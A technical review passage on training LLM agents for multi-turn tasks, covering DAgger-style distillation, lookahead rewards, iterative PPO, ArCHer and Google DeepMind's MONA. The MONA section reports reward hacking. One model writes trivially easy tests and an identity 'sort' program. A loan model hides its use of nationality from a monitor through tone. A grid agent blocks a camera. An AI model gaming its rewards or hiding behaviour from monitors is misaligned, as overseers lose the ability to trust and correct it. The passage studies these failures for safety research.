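Labelling every state is tedious for a person, but a stronger language model can do it on demand. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, Li and colleagues used a 30-billion-parameter coding model to teach software engineering to student models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. At each turn, they randomly choose whether to send the teacher's or the student's action to the environment. The teacher writes the action it would take in every state, and the student trains on those actions with the ordinary supervised loss. This method needs only the teacher's text, so the teacher could be a closed model that doesn't reveal its token probabilities.

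A second version collects data the way AggreVaTe does. The student acts for a random number of turns, up to about 40, and then the teacher finishes the task. This version doesn't use AggreVaTe's value feedback, since the training target is still the teacher's action and every turn has the same weight.

The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that each model fixed. Li and colleagues used 466 of the 500 issues because the other 34 would not build.

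| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| GRPO | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| SFT on teacher trajectories | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger did best at both sizes, but plain SFT achieved about 70% of DAgger's improvement. DAgger solved 18 more issues than on-policy distillation with the smaller student and 17 more with the larger one. A score near 25% on 466 issues has a standard error of about 2 percentage points, so neither lead would be convincing alone. The order is the same at both sizes, which strengthens the evidence.

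The baselines also had different training data. SFT used 684 teacher trajectories that had passed the tests. DAgger and on-policy distillation each collected five rounds of 512 attempts and dropped only those that didn't end in a valid patch, so they could have had almost four times as many trajectories. GRPO had eight attempts at each of 293 tasks and no teacher, so its low score is weak evidence about RL. Some of DAgger's lead over SFT may come from having more data. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by comparing the 4B models at equal numbers of training samples. On a fixed subset of 100 SWE-bench issues, SFT peaked at 20% then fell to 19%, while DAgger reached 26%. On-policy distillation is the fairest baseline because it had the same number of rounds and optimiser settings as DAgger.

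The researchers measured covariate shift by letting the 4B student attempt 100 tasks and comparing its token probabilities with the teacher's in the states it reached. They used reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree. Under SFT, the divergence dropped from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. Under both mixed methods, it stayed near 0.10 after the initial drop. On-policy distillation directly minimizes this divergence, yet the divergence was still near 0.126 after about 3,000 samples.

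Covariate shift would explain the rise in divergence under SFT, but so could overfitting to 684 trajectories. Measuring the divergence in new states that the *teacher* reaches would help separate the two explanations, because overfitting should raise it there as well.

The student also took only about 28% of turns on average in this experiment, fewer than the name DAgger suggests. The teacher's share, β, was 1 in the first round, 0.8 in the second and 0.6 in the remaining three. Even in those last three rounds, the student had only about a 1% chance of taking any given five turns in a row, whereas after training it takes every turn. DAgger's original guarantee requires the average β to approach zero, so it doesn't cover this schedule. The experiment is better evidence for adding some student mistakes to the teacher's trajectories than for training on the student's own attempts alone.

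Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the student more control in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs*. The student finishes an attempt, and the teacher then replaces only the earliest wrong step. The student continues from there, and the teacher can correct further errors, up to five attempts in all. Successful trajectories become training data, so most of each example is the student's own work.

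For a task of H turns and an error rate of e, the paper derives a bound of He wrong actions for this method, against eH(H − 1)/2 for cloning. For 50 turns and an error rate of 1%, the bounds are 0.5 and 12.25. However, each wrong action counts as at most 1, so the bound does not cover a mistake that ruins the task even when every later action is correct. After a further stage of RL, the paper's 7-billion-parameter student came close to its 72-billion-parameter teacher on 12 benchmarks, so that result can't be attributed to corrections alone.

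### When the teacher judges unfamiliar states

In on-policy distillation, the student writes every turn and the teacher only scores what the student wrote. The student gets feedback in the states it reaches, which is where it needs it, but these can include states the teacher would never reach. The teacher can still assign probabilities to text in those states, but they aren't always a good training signal.

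Suppose a student model playing a text-based household game has opened the same empty drawer three times. Language models tend to continue patterns in their context, so the teacher and student might both give "open the drawer" a probability of 0.5. The weight is then log(0.5/0.5) = 0, and training does not correct the mistake. Without the repetition in its context, the teacher might have given the action a probability of 0.05, for a weight of about −2.3.

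In *On-Policy Distillation with Curriculum Turn-level Guidance for Multi-turn Agents*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) looked for this problem by measuring the teacher's perplexity on the student's text, which is higher when the teacher assigns the text a lower probability. Perplexity grew from turn to turn and fell only slightly between training steps 100 and 200. They interpret this as the teacher's supervision becoming less reliable. The measurement doesn't settle whether it does, because perplexity is also high when a teacher correctly assigns a very low probability to a bad action.

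A seemingly opposite finding makes their interpretation more plausible. *ATOD* (Tan, Zong and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap between the teacher's and the student's log-probabilities on late turns, where the student remained uncertain. Both observations make sense if both models are uncertain late in a flawed attempt. They would then both assign the student's text a low probability, which would keep the gap small. A small gap late in an attempt is therefore poor evidence that the student has learned what to do.

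*SAGE-OPD* (Zhou, Zhang et al., 2026) adds that scoring every token can penalise a good action merely because the teacher would have phrased it differently or reached the goal by another route. In a single reply, this does little harm beyond some needless imitation, but over many turns it also wastes training signal on actions that needed no correction.

### Four repairs from 2026

The *curriculum* of Li, Zheng and colleagues keeps early attempts close to situations the teacher can handle. The teacher takes every turn at the start of training, then fewer and fewer, and none during the last fifth. Averaged over three student sizes and three sets of tasks, this raised the success rate by a relative 25.5% over plain on-policy distillation. The absolute gain was modest. The 1.7-billion-parameter student's success rate rose from 16.1% to 19.9%.

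Withdrawing the teacher was essential. When the teacher took a fixed 25%, 50% or 75% of turns throughout training, the same student succeeded on 16.1%, 15.6% and 14.8% of tasks, no better than plain distillation. With more help, its partial-credit score rose but it completed fewer tasks. Li, Zheng and colleagues suggest that it learned to reproduce the teacher's intermediate steps but had too little practice at recovering without help. The 60% floor in the DAgger experiment may therefore be a weakness, though that experiment used different tasks and training losses.

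In SAGE-OPD's *selective intervention*, the student takes every turn, but the teacher corrects only some of them. If the environment returns a clear failure, such as an invalid command, the turn gets full weight in training. Otherwise the teacher rates the turn as needing no correction, a weak one or a strong one, which gives it a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1. The method then reduces the weight when the teacher's next-token predictions are uncertain. In unseen rooms of the household game ALFWorld, a 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher succeeded 70.1% of the time, up from 61.9% with plain distillation.

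Some of that gain may come from the extra teacher queries, since plain distillation with twice as many attempts reached 64.9%. With a 32-billion-parameter teacher, the same student scored 73.9%, slightly below the 74.9% it reached with plain distillation. Using the teacher's judgments without the confidence adjustment raised the score to 79.1%, so choosing which turns to correct may help more than giving the teacher less weight when its confidence is low.

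*Turn weighting* in ATOD needs no extra judgments. For each turn, it computes the disagreement d between teacher and student and the student's uncertainty h, both scaled from 0 to 1 within the attempt. The weight is

w = 1 − (1 − d)(1 − h).

A late turn with little disagreement but high uncertainty, say d = 0.1 and h = 0.8, gets a weight of 0.82. If both are 0.1, the weight is only 0.19. Tan and colleagues report an average success rate 4.16 percentage points above plain distillation, but their method also shifts gradually from distillation to RL, so we can't tell from that average how much the weighting contributed.

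In *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the teacher reviews the student's attempts and, for each wrong action, writes a better action and a *textual critique* explaining the mistake. The training example keeps the wrong action in the context, followed by a message that it was wrong, and the student learns to produce the critique and then the better action. The student gets no such messages after training. Across four student models and two sets of tasks, this method beat training on the corrected actions alone in all eight comparisons. The gains ranged from 1.4 to 27.3 percentage points and averaged 8.4, though the largest gain accounts for much of that average.

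In every comparison where both kept the mistake in the context, training on the explanation alone also beat training on the correction alone, possibly because an explanation such as "the refund policy requires a check first" applies to many situations, while a corrected action applies to one.

The teacher's critiques depended heavily on information the student didn't have, such as reference solutions and the scoring criteria. On the customer-service tasks, removing this information lowered success by about 7.5 points on average across three students. The extra information made the critiques more useful, although better-informed experts can mislead a student who copies their actions. Even the largest student, which served as its own teacher, improved when it had this information during the review.

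Zeng and colleagues also compared critiques with ordinary cloning, and the results differed by task. On the shopping benchmark WebShop, three students cloned from successful expert trajectories scored between 15% and 19%, lower than before training. They kept searching for new products until they ran out of turns. When trained on critiques instead, the students scored between 59% and 65%. On the customer-service tasks, however, cloning beat critiques for two of the three students, and for those two an equal mix of expert trajectories and critiques worked better than either alone.

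## The case for single-turn training with a reward that looks ahead

Cloning and correction both need an expert who can show the model a better action. Single-turn RL needs only a score for each reply, and developers have mature tools for it, but in the Springfield example it taught the model to guess instead of asking. Defenders of single-turn training blame the score rather than the practice of training one turn at a time. If the reward for each reply reflects its effect on later turns, a model can learn to plan for a whole task even though every update uses only one turn.

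### What plain single-turn RL fails to teach

In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on 8,000 questions in two ways. The baseline answered each question once. The other version had one to five attempts per question and got a message to try again after a wrong answer. It earned +1 for a correct answer on any attempt, with no penalty for extra attempts.

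On five mathematics benchmarks, the multi-attempt model averaged 45.6% with one attempt and 52.5% with two, while the baseline averaged 42.3% and 43.2%. The multi-attempt model therefore fixed about 13% of its errors on the second try, and the baseline fixed less than 2%. Both models were told only that their answer was wrong, so they differed in how they responded, and the baseline may have mostly repeated its first attempt.

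The multi-attempt model's lead on the first attempt is less certain. It was ahead on only two of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which contain 30 and 40 problems. Across the two, it solved six more problems than the baseline. The baseline was ahead on MATH500 and OlympiadBench, which are much larger.

The multi-attempt model also differed from the baseline in two ways at once. Its objective counted later attempts, and it practised on second attempts, which the baseline never saw. A wrong first answer doesn't prevent a right second one, so this looks like what *COBALT* calls a one-step recoverable task. Single-turn RL on prompts that already contain a failed attempt might teach the same skill. The result is good evidence that a model won't learn to use feedback if its training never includes any, but weaker evidence that the objective has to count later attempts.

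For that, a better test keeps the conversations long and changes what the judge compares. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024), Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues built a simulated classroom. One small language model plays a teacher who has to explain a topic. Another plays a student who may prefer lectures, discussion or hands-on work, and the teacher doesn't know which. A larger model, Gemini Ultra, supplied the preferences that the teacher learned from. They came in three forms:

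- **Single replies.** The judge saw two possible replies at the same point in a conversation and chose the one with the better effect on the conversation overall.
- **Continued replies.** The conversation ran on to its end from each of the two replies, and the judge compared the finished conversations.
- **Whole conversations.** The judge compared two conversations that had run separately from the start.

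The single-turn methods used the first two forms, and the multi-turn methods used comparisons of whole conversations. When all the teachers were trained by fitting a reward model and then optimising against it, a judge preferred the multi-turn teacher to the one trained on single replies 60% of the time, and to the one trained on continued replies 59% of the time. The best multi-turn method, which learns directly from preferences without a reward model, raised these figures to 65% and 63%.

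The size of the advantage depended on the model and the judge. With Gemini Ultra as the judge, the multi-turn teacher beat the one trained on single replies 55% of the time with 770 million parameters and 82% of the time with 3 billion. In the first set of comparisons, though, the teacher trained on single replies did slightly better than the multi-turn one against the supervised model that both started from (84% to 79%). Language models judged simulated lessons, so the percentages may not carry over to human students.

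The teacher trained on continued replies is a problem for the defence of single-turn training. Its reward looked ahead to the end of the lesson, but the teacher still lost. It didn't even beat the teacher trained on single replies, which the judge preferred 51.5% of the time. Shani and colleagues suggest several reasons. One is that a reply's value is estimated for the policy that produced the continuation, so the estimate becomes biased as training changes that policy. If so, the remedy is to re-estimate the values as the model improves.

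### Putting the future into the reward

The defence starts from a standard result in RL. Let Q\*(s,a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on. The best policy then chooses, in every state,

π\*(s) = argmax Q\*(s,a),

where the maximum runs over the actions a. This is a single-turn problem with Q\* as its reward. The difficulty is that anyone who knew Q\* would already have solved the task, so developers need a substitute for it.

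In the blog post *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah distinguish two ways a trained model can acquire foresight. It can come from optimisation, when the algorithm credits an early action with later rewards, or from the reward itself, when whoever sets the reward for an action has already considered its future usefulness. Multi-turn RL relies mostly on optimisation, but single-turn training has to rely on the reward, so its success depends on who or what judges each action's future usefulness.

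### A value function learned from outcomes

One source of judgement is the record of how earlier attempts ended. In *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO*, Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, consider an assistant that suggests messages for a business to send to its customers. The business can send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. Success means that the customer eventually buys something or, for example, shares contact details. Their method repeats a cycle:

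1. The current policy π makes suggestions in a large batch of real conversations.
2. Each suggestion gets a label, which is the discounted reward that followed in the rest of its conversation.
3. A model learns to predict these labels. Its predictions estimate Q(s,a) for the current policy, written Q^π(s,a).
4. Single-turn RL trains a new policy π′, with the estimate of Q^π as its reward model. The paper uses PPO, a common policy-gradient algorithm.
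5. The new policy replaces the old one, and the cycle starts again.

Training in step 4 never involves more than one new reply. It still improves the whole conversation, provided that π′ chooses actions with at least as high an average Q^π as π does in every state. The proof switches from π to π′ one turn at a time, much like the argument for the recoverability bound. Each switch changes the expected return by the average advantage of one action under π, which is zero or more by assumption. Adding up the switches gives

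J(π′) − J(π) = E[ Σ A^π(s,a) ] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the turns of a trajectory that π′ produces. Jiang and colleagues prove the version with discounted rewards. They acknowledge that the argument is ordinary dynamic programming. Its practical value is that existing single-turn software can do the optimisation.

An invented example shows why the cycle has to repeat. A coding agent can patch a bug immediately, which works 50% of the time, or run the tests first. If it runs the tests and uses the output, it succeeds 90% of the time. If it ignores the output, it has wasted a turn and succeeds 40% of the time. At first, the agent uses the output on only 10% of occasions, so the value of running the tests is

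0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.45.

The first round of single-turn training therefore teaches the agent to patch immediately, but it also teaches the agent to use test output in states where it already has it. When the developer estimates Q again, the value of running the tests is about 0.9, so the second round teaches the agent to run them. Each round improves the policy, but a method that estimated Q only once would leave the agent patching without running the tests first.

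The second round works only if the agent still runs the tests occasionally. Jiang and colleagues raise the same concern about a nearly deterministic policy, since the estimate of Q is then reliable for very few actions. They suggest prompting the assistant to vary its tone, emoji use and message length during data collection. But the outcomes then reflect the more varied policy, so estimating Q for the original one takes a more complicated method than averaging the outcomes.

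Errors in Q can also remove the guarantee. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most ε for any state and action, and training comes within δ of the best possible objective in each state. The estimate may overrate the new policy's actions by ε and underrate the old policy's by ε. The average advantage of the new policy's action is then at least

β · KL − δ − 2ε,

where KL measures how far the policy has moved from the old one in that state, and β is the weight of the penalty on moving. The KL term is positive because training accepts a move only if the estimated gain covers the penalty.

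If we ignore the terms in β and δ, an error of 0.02 permits a loss of 0.04 on each turn. Over 20 turns, the success rate could fall by 80 percentage points, even though an error of 0.02 would be excellent by most standards. This worst case requires every error to be in the harmful direction, which is unlikely by chance. Optimisation makes it more likely because it favours the actions with the highest estimates, including those whose estimates are too high.

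The theorem also requires the new policy to be an improvement in the states that it reaches, but its training prompts come from conversations with the old policy. This is the same problem of covariate shift, and collecting fresh data in the next round reduces it, much as in DAgger.

Repeated estimation addresses the staleness that Shani and colleagues suspected, but we can't tell whether it would have closed their gap. Jiang and colleagues give proofs but no experimental results. Their method differs from *ArCHer*, which keeps updating its value estimates while the policy trains, and from REFUEL, which needs two continuations from the same point in a conversation. A business can't easily get those from a real customer. All three methods use the return of the whole conversation to train each turn, so by that standard the method of Jiang and colleagues is multi-turn RL carried out with a single-turn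 optimiser.

### Rewards from an expert's trajectories

An expert's successful trajectories can supply the foresight instead. In *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) turned every state in each trajectory into a separate single-turn problem. The model reasons about the state and chooses an action. It receives a reward of 1 if the action matches the expert's and 0 otherwise, plus a small reward for correct formatting. This stage of training uses GRPO and doesn't require the model to act in the environment.

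A reward for matching the expert's action takes later turns into account because the expert's trajectory is the shortest one that completes the task. Any other action makes it impossible to finish in the fewest turns, so the probability of finishing that quickly is the probability of matching the expert on every turn. If the model matches 90% of the time, independently on each turn, it completes a ten-turn task by the shortest route 35% of the time. At a 95% match rate, this rises to 60%, so modest single-turn gains can produce large gains on the whole task.

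The formal guarantee is weaker than this arithmetic suggests. Let P(s) be the probability of finishing from state s in the fewest possible turns, and K the number of turns that the shortest route still needs. Then

P\_trained(s) ≥ P\_before(s) − 4δK.

Here δ bounds how much a policy's behavior can differ between a state it meets in use and a similar training state where the expert would take the same action. The proof assumes a deterministic environment, a single shortest solution, and GRPO training that has converged. It also assumes that every state the model meets in use has a similar training state.

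This bound limits how much harm training can do but doesn't guarantee improvement. With δ = 0.01 and ten turns left, it allows the success probability to fall by as much as 40 percentage points. It also counts a detour as a failure even if the model later completes the task, so it can't show whether the model recovers from mistakes.

Hu and colleagues tested the method in Robotouille, a simulated kitchen where an agent moves between stations to assemble a recipe. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model provided about 100 successful trajectories for each recipe, filtered to keep the shortest. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student on these trajectories, first with SFT and then with single-turn GRPO. The table gives success rates on ten new kitchen layouts, averaged over three trials.

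| Recipe | 70B expert | 14B model, prompted only | 1.5B student, SFT | 1.5B student, SFT and GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burger (up to 10 steps) | 53% | 10% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger (up to 15 steps) | 73% | 10% | 57% | 70% |
| Double cheeseburger (up to 23 steps) | 20% | 0% | 13% | 30% |

The student beat its teacher on two recipes, probably because the filter kept only the teacher's successes. Its lead on the double cheeseburger was 10 percentage points, which is a difference of one kitchen layout. The improvement over SFT on the plain burger is much larger, and it doesn't depend on GRPO, since three other RL algorithms reached between 60% and 70%.

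It may seem strange that rewarding the expert's actions works better than cloning them. In a given state, the expected reward is π(a\*|s), the probability of the expert's action a\*. Its gradient is

π(a\*|s) · ∇ log π(a\*|s),

which is the gradient for cloning that action, multiplied by its current probability. The likely difference is in the reasoning. SFT trains the student to reproduce the expert's recorded thoughts, while a reward for the action lets the student find any line of thought that leads to it. The student also had 50 more passes over the data after SFT, and that may account for some of the gain.

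The method coped fairly well with imperfect demonstrations. When the researchers replaced the expert's action with a worse one in half the states, while keeping every trajectory successful, burger performance fell from 73% to 50%. Foresight transferred only from longer recipes to shorter ones. A student trained on double cheeseburgers made burgers 50% of the time and cheeseburgers 37%, but a student trained on burgers failed at both longer recipes every time.

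Hu and colleagues adopted single-turn training because multi-turn RL is resource-intensive and its rewards are sparse. Their results show that single-turn RL can greatly improve on cloning alone, but they didn't include multi-turn RL among their baselines, so the results don't show how much performance a developer gives up by avoiding it.

### An overseer who approves each step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind treat training one step at a time as a safety measure. Their 2025 paper *MONA* addresses *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it. A multi-step reward hack combines at least two steps, neither of which would earn the reward alone. For example, a model might disable a check and later exploit its absence. Multi-turn RL reinforces the early step because of the later reward, even if a human overseer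 sees nothing wrong with either step.

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state, the model learns to choose the action that maximises

r\_I(s,a) + r\_A(s,a).

The first term is the immediate reward, and the second is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps never count towards an earlier action. Therefore, even if the overseer doesn't detect a scheme, training doesn't reward the model for preparing it unless the preparation itself looks useful to the overseer.

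The approval has to be a prediction made without seeing what the action led to. Standard preference training for chatbots already comes close to this, since raters usually judge a reply before anyone knows how the conversation will end.

#### Coding and loan decisions

In the coding experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for each problem, then a program to solve it. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the program depended mainly on how many of the model's own tests it passed. Ordinary RL and MONA used the same rewards, but only ordinary RL let the program's reward influence how the model wrote tests.

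After about 500 training steps, ordinary RL had taught the model to write easy tests. Asked to write a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten tests that all used the numbers 1 to 5, already in order, and then a program that returned its input unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote a program that sorted the list. Across ten runs of each method, ordinary RL earned more measured reward, but MONA did better on separate, high-quality tests that neither model had seen.

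The set-up was somewhat artificial. The researchers told the model that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions, because it was otherwise too good at these problems for training to improve it. The reward also penalised long programs, which slightly favoured returning the input over sorting it.

A second experiment used simulated loan applications. The model summarises an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the synthetic data, nationality predicts the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicts it 70% of the time. Correct decisions earn +1 and wrong ones −1, so a model that ignores nationality can average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

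The model trained with MONA scored close to 0.4. The model trained with ordinary RL scored higher, although a monitor almost never found a mention of nationality in its summaries. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively when the applicant was English, and to use that tone when making the decision. Swapping the nationality on an application, and nothing else, greatly reduced the model's score.

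The researchers then changed the approval signal by having a frozen copy of the model read each summary and make the loan decision. They used the reward for that decision as the summary's approval score. Training still optimised only one step, but the hack came back because the model learned to sway the frozen copy through tone. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval must depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on the plan's results.

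That result matters for learned Q-functions like the one in Jiang and colleagues' method, which is estimated from outcomes. If a misleading message tends to end in a purchase, its estimated value will be high and single-turn training will reinforce it. Optimising one turn at a time therefore does not protect against multi-step reward hacking if the reward comes from what happened later.

#### The camera and the boxes

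The grid-world experiment has longer tasks, of up to 50 steps. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a four-by-four grid. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent first blocks the camera's view with one of the boxes, it can push both into the hole and collect the reward twice.

Farquhar and colleagues varied the number of steps over which they optimised the agent's behaviour. The agent did the task as intended with one step and accurate approval, but increasingly blocked the camera as the horizon grew. In a version with a neural network, ordinary RL ended up hacking the reward 91.5% of the time and doing the intended task 7.7% of the time, according to the released data that Heath (2026) analysed in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. MONA never hacked the reward and did the intended task 99.9% of the time. MONA also retrained an agent that started out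 always blocking the camera, so it does more than keep agents from discovering that strategy.

The approval in these runs was ideal because the researchers computed it from a policy that already performed the task correctly. No one would have such a policy for a hard new problem. When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer optimisation horizon to do well. They could still find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking, but the longer horizon reduced the safety margin.

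Heath replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. One classifier predicted whether an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted whether it belonged to a hack, and the reward was the difference between their predictions. In the best run, the agent never hacked the reward, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. Training lasted 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. A classifier trained to recognise hacks also departs from MONA's main premise that the overseer may not be able to recognise them. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about either the safety or the eventual capability of MONA with a realistic overseer.

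#### What MONA costs

A model trained with MONA will, almost by definition, earn less of the measured reward than one trained with ordinary RL. The loss matters most when no overseer would recognise the best strategy in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer judging the move by how promising it seemed would have discouraged it.

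A model trained with MONA can still outperform the people who oversee it. If the approval for an action equals the expected return from taking that action and then letting an expert take over, the trained model does at least as well as the expert in every state. The proof is the policy-improvement argument that Jiang and colleagues use, with the expert in place of the current policy. Their method repeats the improvement step from each new policy, so the policy can move further and further from anything a person would have planned. MONA improves on the expert only once, which limits both what the model can achieve and how far it can depart from plans that people understand.

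Farquhar and colleagues proposed MONA for later systems whose strategies people might not be able to evaluate. They didn't recommend it for the models of 2025, for which they thought monitoring and fixing individual hacks was enough. MONA doesn't prevent a hack that fits into one step, such as a program that recognises each test input and returns the expected answer. Smaller steps make such hacks easier to notice but leave more of the planning to the overseer. MONA also removes only the training incentive for multi-step hacks, so a model could still pursue one for other reasons or arrive at one by accident because each step looked good.

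### Choosing a source of foresight

| Source of the reward | What it needs | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Q-function learned from outcomes | Many finished attempts by each new version of the model, and an outcome that measures what people want | Actions that the data rarely contain; outcomes that the model can game |
| Expert trajectories | Short, successful demonstrations in states like those the model will meet | Tasks with several good routes; mistakes that take the model off the expert's route |
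| Overseer's approval | Someone who can predict how useful a step will be without seeing its result | Good strategies that the overseer can't appreciate; hacks within one step |

The classroom experiment of Shani and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much performance is lost with two of these sources. A judge who compares single replies by their likely effect on the conversation has a role close to that of MONA's overseer. Comparing finished continuations instead is close to one round of a learned Q-function. Training on either kind of judgment lost to multi-turn training by about 60 to 40 under the same recipe, and neither clearly beat the other. Seeing how the lesson ended therefore had no measurable benefit over predicting it, at least when the estimates weren't updated as the teacher changed.

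The choice between the two depends on how far a developer trusts the outcome measure. A completed purchase or a passing test is easy to record, and a learned Q-function can use thousands of such results without anyone having to predict them. But the model in the coding experiment passed its tests because it had written easy ones. When a model can influence its own evaluation, training on approval that doesn't depend on the result may produce a better model, even though that model's measured reward is lower.

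## The case for multi-turn reinforcement learning with learned values

The method of Jiang and colleagues needs a large new batch of conversations each time the policy changes, which is expensive when every attempt involves a live website or a person. A group based mainly at Berkeley argues that developers should train on the return of the whole task and also keep learning from old attempts. The group uses a value function updated throughout training to do both.

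### Reusing old attempts

PPO and similar methods train on the current model's attempts and then discard them. An older attempt can be misleading because its outcome partly reflects mistakes the current model would no longer make.

Part of the record doesn't go out of date, however. If the model took action a in state s, received reward r and reached state s′, that is still evidence about the environment after the model has changed. *Temporal-difference (TD) learning* uses each recorded turn to fit

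Q(s,a) ≈ r + γV(s′).

The discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so later rewards count a little less. Only V(s′) depends on how the model behaves from s′ onward, and the learner can re-estimate it as the model improves.

Suppose an early model asked which Springfield office the user meant, got a clear reply, ignored it and guessed wrong. The return was 0, so a method that uses only returns treats the attempt as evidence against asking. TD learning uses the value of the state after the user's reply. If the current model answers correctly from that state 95% of the time, and V reflects this, the same attempt becomes evidence for asking.

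The disadvantage is that TD learning trains one estimate on another (*bootstrapping*), so an error in V(s′) passes into Q(s,a) and from there to earlier turns.

### Tokens or whole replies

A developer who wants to learn values has to decide what counts as one action. Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL) treats every token as an action. It learns token values from recorded data, then uses them to adjust the token probabilities of a behaviour-cloned model. A game of 20 turns with up to 64 tokens each can contain 1,280 actions, and bootstrapping has to carry the final reward back through all of them. Zhou and colleagues, who developed ArCHer, found that ILQL took more than ten days to converge on one task, while filtered behaviour cloning took less than a day.

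CHAI, an earlier method for dialogue, treats the whole reply, or *utterance*, as one action. The same game then has only 20 actions, but each comes from an enormous set. GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows roughly 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. To avoid searching them all, CHAI has a frozen, cloned model propose a few replies and then chooses the one with the highest Q-value.

That limits how far the policy can improve. If the frozen model writes a useful question 2% of the time, five proposals include one only about 10% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues ran CHAI with five proposals, it already took about four times as long as their own method.

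### How ArCHer works

ArCHer learns values for whole replies but trains the model to write each reply token by token. It describes the task as two nested decision processes.

| | Upper level | Lower level |
|---|---|---|
| State | Everything before this turn | The same, plus the tokens written so far in this turn |
| Action | A whole reply | One token |
| Reward | The environment's reward | The reply's advantage, given after its last token |
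| End | The task ends | The model ends its turn |

On a shopping site, "search[queen-sized bed, black]" is one action at the upper level, and each token in it is an action at the lower level. Training repeats four steps:

1. The current policy acts in the environment. Each turn (s, a, r, s′) goes into a *replay buffer*, which also holds turns from earlier versions of the policy.
2. The Q-network trains on turns from the buffer to minimise (Q(s,a) − r − γV̄(s′))².
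3. The V-network trains to minimise (V(s) − Q̄(s,a))². The state comes from the buffer, but the reply a is a new one from the current policy.
4. The policy writes more replies to states from the buffer, and training maximises E[ A(s,a) · Σ log π(aᵢ | s, a₁…aᵢ₋₁) ], where A = Q − V and the sum runs over the tokens of the reply.

The bars mark copies of the networks that slowly track the current ones, which keeps the training targets from changing too quickly. ArCHer also trains two versions of Q and V and uses the lower estimates to guard against overestimation.

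Sampling from the current policy in step 3 brings the values up to date, so the old turns stay useful. Step 4 doesn't involve the environment, because the Q-network, or *critic*, judges the model's replies instead. In the common formula for training methods, the states come from past attempts by any version of the model, the actions come from the current version, and the weight is a learned advantage.

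Step 4 is ordinary single-turn RL with the advantage in place of a reward model's score. Jiang and colleagues later based their whole method on this simplification.

Since every token in a reply gets the same weight, the updates can be noisy when replies are long. An optional network can reduce this noise by predicting the advantage from a partly written reply, and training subtracts the prediction from the next token's weight. This helped a lot on a city-guessing game with longer and more varied replies, but it requires training another network.

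### Why a critic for whole replies might be more accurate

Zhou and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to prefer whole replies. Let L be the largest number of tokens in a reply. They discount by γ for each reply in one case and by γ^(1/L) for each token in the other, so a full-length reply is discounted equally in both. With the same data, their worst-case bound on the squared error of the advantages is larger for the token-level critic by a factor of

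γ√L.

With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, the factor is 7.6. The critic for whole replies also needs less flexibility to represent the values it must learn. Treating replies as single actions doesn't increase the variety of data the critic needs, because a dataset that covers an attempt reply by reply also covers it token by token. But the factor compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't show how much two real critics would differ.

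### What the ArCHer experiments found

The experiments used five tasks. In Twenty Questions, the model asks yes-or-no questions to identify a hidden word from a list of 157, and a second, easier version uses only ten words. In Guess My City, it can ask open questions to identify one of 100 cities. The other two tasks were a text-based detective game and the shopping benchmark WebShop, which gives partial credit for buying a similar item. In most experiments, the policy was a GPT-2 model with about 100 million parameters that had first been trained to imitate imperfect examples.

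ArCHer finished well ahead of PPO, CHAI and filtered cloning on four tasks and tied with the best of these on the detective game. Filtered cloning learned quickly and then stopped improving. CHAI improved faster than ArCHer at first but often finished lower, as expected from its frozen model. On WebShop, the trained GPT-2 outperformed GPT-3.5 with an expert-written prompt.

In Twenty Questions, each turn without a correct guess loses one point, so the worst possible return is −20. PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to rise just above −17, while ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000, which is the basis for the claim that ArCHer is 100 times as efficient. But −17 is a low target, since plain cloning on recorded games reached −16.8. The ratio therefore reflects how fast the two methods started to learn, not how well they finally played. PPO improved steadily only with at least 1,024 new games for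 each update, which suggests that noisy gradients were a large part of its problem.

A test of the replay buffer gives more direct evidence that old data helps. In Guess My City, training was unstable when the buffer held only the 48 most recent games and stable when the buffer was larger. Beyond a certain size, adding more old games made no difference.

Zhou and colleagues also trained on recorded Twenty Questions games without letting the model play.

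| Offline method | Average return |
|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | −16.8 |
| Filtered behaviour cloning | −15.4 |
| ArCHer, adapted for offline data | −14.1 |
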